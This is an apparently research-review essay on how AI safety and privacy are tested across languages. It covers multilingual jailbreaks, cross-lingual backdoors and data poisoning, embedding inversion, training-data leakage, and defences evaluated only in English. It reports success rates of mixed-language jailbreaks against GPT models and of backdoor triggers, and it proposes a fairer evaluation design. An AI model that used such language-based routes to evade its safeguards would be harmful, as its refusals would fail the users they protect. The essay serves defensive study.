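The age of a finding matters because developers can fix the weaknesses it describes. Researchers have found that safety training was weaker in some low-resource languages, where models complied with harmful requests more often. According to Onuoha and colleagues, a 2026 study by Marx and Dunaiski found that developers had largely fixed this for single translated prompts. Longer conversations in the same languages still produced harmful answers in roughly 42% to 71% of cases, depending on the model and language. Translation quality explained most of the remaining variation between languages.

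Backdoors may not follow the same course. A developer who knows about a jailbreak can train the model to refuse it, but can't do the same for a trigger that nobody has found. It is also unclear whether more capable models are more vulnerable, as He and colleagues suggest, and settling this would require tests on current models.

One reason an attacker might poison data in a small language rather than in English is that the filters are weaker. He and colleagues also cite earlier work which found that only a tiny fraction of the sentences in some web collections for low-resource languages were usable. Poisoned text is hard to notice among so much bad text, but that doesn't make the backdoor any more likely to spread.

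### Defences tested in English

The filters that failed on Malay–Javanese data seem to support the fourth premise, but the evidence from other defences is mixed.

*AnchorRep* (2026) provides a counterexample. This defence uses a "refusal direction", a pattern in a model's internal vectors associated with refusing a request. The researchers extracted the pattern from English text, then tested the defence on 100 harmful prompts, each in English, Spanish and Chinese. They judged all 1,200 responses by hand. The table shows how many of the 100 prompts got a harmful answer.

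| Model | English | Spanish | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, undefended | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Llama 3 8B, defended | 1 | 3 | 6 |
| Mistral 7B, undefended | 5 | 12 | 5 |
| Mistral 7B, defended | 0 | 2 | 2 |

The improvement in Spanish on Mistral, from 12 to 2, is unlikely to be due to chance. The change in Chinese could be due to chance, and Llama gave too few harmful answers for the defence to make much difference. Spanish and Chinese also have plenty of training text, so the defence might still fail in a language with less, such as Hausa.

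Alanova, Minko and colleagues (2026) got less encouraging results in *Cross-Lingual Jailbreak Detection via Semantic Codebooks*. They tested a detector in four languages that compares each prompt's embedding with those of known English jailbreaks. On more varied collections of harmful prompts, its AUC was only about 0.60 to 0.70. AUC is the probability that the detector scores a random harmful prompt higher than a random harmless one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. But the researchers link the decline to more varied prompts, which might defeat the detector in English too.

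Studies of safety filters give mixed results. Lemofouet and colleagues describe SEALGuard, a filter for Southeast Asian languages. It improved the rate of successful defence by 48% over LlamaGuard, a filter built mainly for English. They also cite work on detecting toxic text in which translating the text into English first worked better than using a multilingual classifier for most low-resource languages. An English tool may therefore be the best one available if the translation is good enough.

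The literature sometimes states the premise too confidently. *Large Language Models are Easily Confused* cites the Aalborg inversion studies to say that traditional defences for monolingual models are ineffective for multilingual ones. The later ALGEN experiments, however, found that noise protected two multilingual models about as well as the other models tested.

English-only testing understates the risk when a defence works in English but fails in other languages. ONION's failure in Vietnamese doesn't show this, because defences like it often fail in English too. Nazare and colleagues cite a better example. Earlier researchers made models "unlearn" facts in English and found that the facts typically survived word for word in Spanish or Chinese. A developer who checked only in English would have thought the deletion had worked.

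### Three different conclusions

Papers often conflate three claims about English-only testing: that it understates the risk, that it misstates the risk in an unknown direction, and that it misses attacks that are possible only when several languages are involved.

A little notation helps to separate them. Suppose a_l is an attack's success rate in language l, and w_l is the share of the model's use that is in that language. The average success rate across all use is

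Σ w_l a_l

An English-only test gives a_en, the rate in English. It differs from the average by

Σ w_l (a_l − a_en)

The English figure is too low if this sum is positive and too high if it is negative. Nobody knows which is the case without tests in other languages.

The next table compares English with the simple average of the other languages in four experiments. Two come from He and colleagues and Nazare and colleagues, and the other two are the Aalborg inversion attacks.

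| Experiment | English | Average of the others | Number of others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four-language inversion, exact copies | 12.0% | 55.6% | 3 |
| ALGEN inversion of ada-002, Rouge-L | 24.2 | 17.9 | 3 |
| Backdoor in BLOOM, refusals in English | 99.8% | 72.4% | 11 |
| Phone numbers leaked by Llama 3.2 3B | 12.9% | 3.2% | 4 |

#### Too low a figure

Only the first of the four experiments gives an English figure that understates the risk. Some work on altered inputs also suggests that English-only testing understates it. Gemini 1.5 Flash withstood word substitutions best in English, and Lemofouet and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which small changes to Polish text succeeded significantly more often than changes to English text. In both cases, some of the difference could come from substitutions that changed the meaning more in one language than in another.

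English-only testing is more likely to understate the risk when the attacker can choose the language, because the risk then depends on the highest success rate in any language rather than the average. The highest rate can't be below the English one, so an English test can't overstate the risk, although the two rates may be almost equal, as in the BLOOM experiment. When many languages are compared, however, the highest of twelve measured rates will often be high partly by luck.

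Whether the attacker can choose the language depends on the attack. Someone who writes prompts to extract training data can use any language, but someone who steals a company's embeddings has to work with whatever languages the customers wrote in.

Nazare and colleagues argue that testing only in the language of the training text underestimates exposure. That would be true if translated prompts revealed details that English prompts missed. But their main measure is the share of English leaks that prompts in other languages also recover, and those leaks add nothing to the total an English test would find. Their evidence is more worrying for a developer who blocks a leak in English and assumes it's gone.

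#### A figure wrong in an unknown direction

Across the four experiments, English-only testing could understate or overstate the risk. The English figure was 44 percentage points too low in one experiment and 27 points too high in another. The direction of the error depends partly on the experiment's setup. English did well in the BLOOM backdoor attack because the model's pre-training data included English but not German or Korean. English prompts extracted the most phone numbers because the original pages were in English. If the pages had been in Spanish, Spanish prompts would probably have extracted the most.

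A developer therefore can't correct an English result by adding a fixed safety margin for other languages.

#### Missed attacks

The third conclusion has the strongest support because it doesn't depend on comparing scores. English-only testing will not detect CL-Attack or BadLingual, no matter how many inputs it uses.

Prompts that mix languages belong in the same category. In a study that Lemofouet and colleagues cite, such prompts got past the safeguards of GPT-3.5 in 67% of cases and those of GPT-4 in 40%. These laboratory results on old models show that the attacks are possible, but they don't show that criminals use them.

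### Whether speakers should consent

Lent and colleagues describe an ethical problem with testing more languages but don't fully resolve it. Speakers of low-resource languages may have more to lose from an attack. Poorer countries tend to have less digital text in their languages. Even in rich countries, some minority languages, such as many Indigenous languages of Australia, are close to extinction. Creole languages often carry a stigma. But if researchers ignore these languages, attackers may be the first to discover how to exploit them.

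But testing attacks in a small community's language can wrong the people it is meant to protect. Linguists and NLP researchers who work with such communities increasingly ask for their consent and let them decide what technology they want. Using a language only to demonstrate an attack treats it as a tool for experiments, which may alienate its speakers. Publishing the attack could also help people who want to harm them.

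Cybersecurity has a different tradition, in which researchers need permission to test another company's servers but generally don't need it to attack software on their own computers, even if the licence forbids it. By that standard, someone who downloads an open model and attacks it in Tibetan doesn't need anyone's consent. Waiting for consent could also leave speakers exposed for longer. Lent and colleagues ask researchers to weigh the harm of not doing a study as well as the harm of doing it.

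It's often unclear who could give consent. A small language community may have a council or a cultural organisation, but no obvious body could agree on behalf of all Javanese speakers. Consent seems much more important before publishing a trained attack model for a language, because that makes the next attack easier, than before testing a model privately on public text, which puts speakers at little risk.

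As a compromise, Chen and colleagues chose not to train attack models on Yiddish or Meadow Mari. This avoids giving attackers a ready-made tool, but it probably makes both languages look safer than they are, because a real attacker would train on them.

Lent and colleagues recommend that researchers involve speakers from the start and consider whether a study might endanger them. They also recommend telling the affected company 60 to 90 days before publication. None of the 80 papers in their survey reports giving such notice. Advance notice can protect speakers without suppressing the results. However, the company may need to retrain its model to fix the problem, which costs far more than an ordinary software update.

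### What a fair comparison would look like

A fair comparison would start with parallel test texts, which have the same content in every language. Chen and colleagues criticise earlier work for relying on parallel data, because this prevents researchers from studying how information leaks between languages. Researchers could avoid that problem by using parallel texts only for testing and unrelated texts for training.

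The texts should also be complete in every language. With Pythia's vocabulary, for example, a limit of 32 tokens would cut off more than half of the Polish version of a 32-token English text. A character limit would let a Chinese text hold more content than an English one, because each Chinese character carries more meaning.

Translations need to be checked separately for each language. Onuoha and colleagues describe a project that used the same process to translate safety material into Hausa and Swahili. The Swahili text easily met the project's quality standard, but the Hausa text fell short, and a single average for both languages could have hidden the problem. Nazare and colleagues made spot checks and had at least one author proficient in each of their languages, which is a reasonable minimum.

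Translated safety tests also miss harms that are specific to a culture, as Lemofouet and colleagues point out. Translated private text has a similar problem, since a Hausa medical note may not look like a translated American one. Researchers should therefore use parallel translations to measure the effect of the language, and add texts written by native speakers to get a better idea of what real users stand to lose.

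To compare languages fairly, researchers should give the attacker the same amount of training data in every language, including English, and keep the victim model the same. If only 600,000 texts exist in Hindi, they should use 600,000 in German too. They could also train at several smaller sizes to see whether the ranking of languages changes with the amount of data. They should train each attack model several times, because one failed run can make a language look perfectly safe, as happened with Punjabi.

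Computing time is the main obstacle to repeating the experiments. The twenty-language study took about 40,000 GPU hours, so running everything three times would take about 120,000. ALGEN would need much less. At three hours per text generator, five runs in each of twelve languages would take about 180 hours on one GPU.

Scoring should measure what the attacker learns. Before the test, researchers could write a few questions about each text, such as which drug the patient takes or who signed the contract. A speaker who has seen only the reconstruction would answer them. The score would be the percentage of correct answers, which doesn't depend on how a program splits words. A reconstruction in the wrong language could still earn points if the person answering reads that language.

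Speakers should also judge whether an altered text keeps its meaning and whether a model has really refused a request. *AnchorRep* judged responses by hand because undefended models often refused non-English prompts in English and defended ones refused in unusual ways, which made automatic judges unreliable. At least two people should judge each language, and researchers should report how often the judges agree. Onuoha and colleagues found that datasets most often leave out this figure for the language with the fewest resources, where readers need it most.

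The number of texts limits how precise a comparison can be. For a success rate near 50%, the usual 95% margin of error is about 10 percentage points with 100 texts and 4.4 points with 500. Judging 500 texts twice in twelve languages would take 12,000 judgements, so researchers may have to choose between more languages and more precise results.

For backdoors, researchers would also need to poison each language in turn and test every resulting model in every language. With twelve languages, that means twelve poisoned models and 144 success rates, plus a clean model to show how often ordinary mistakes look like successful attacks. They would need separate tests with mixed-language inputs, because a trigger that needs two languages at once would not show up in any of those 144 rates.
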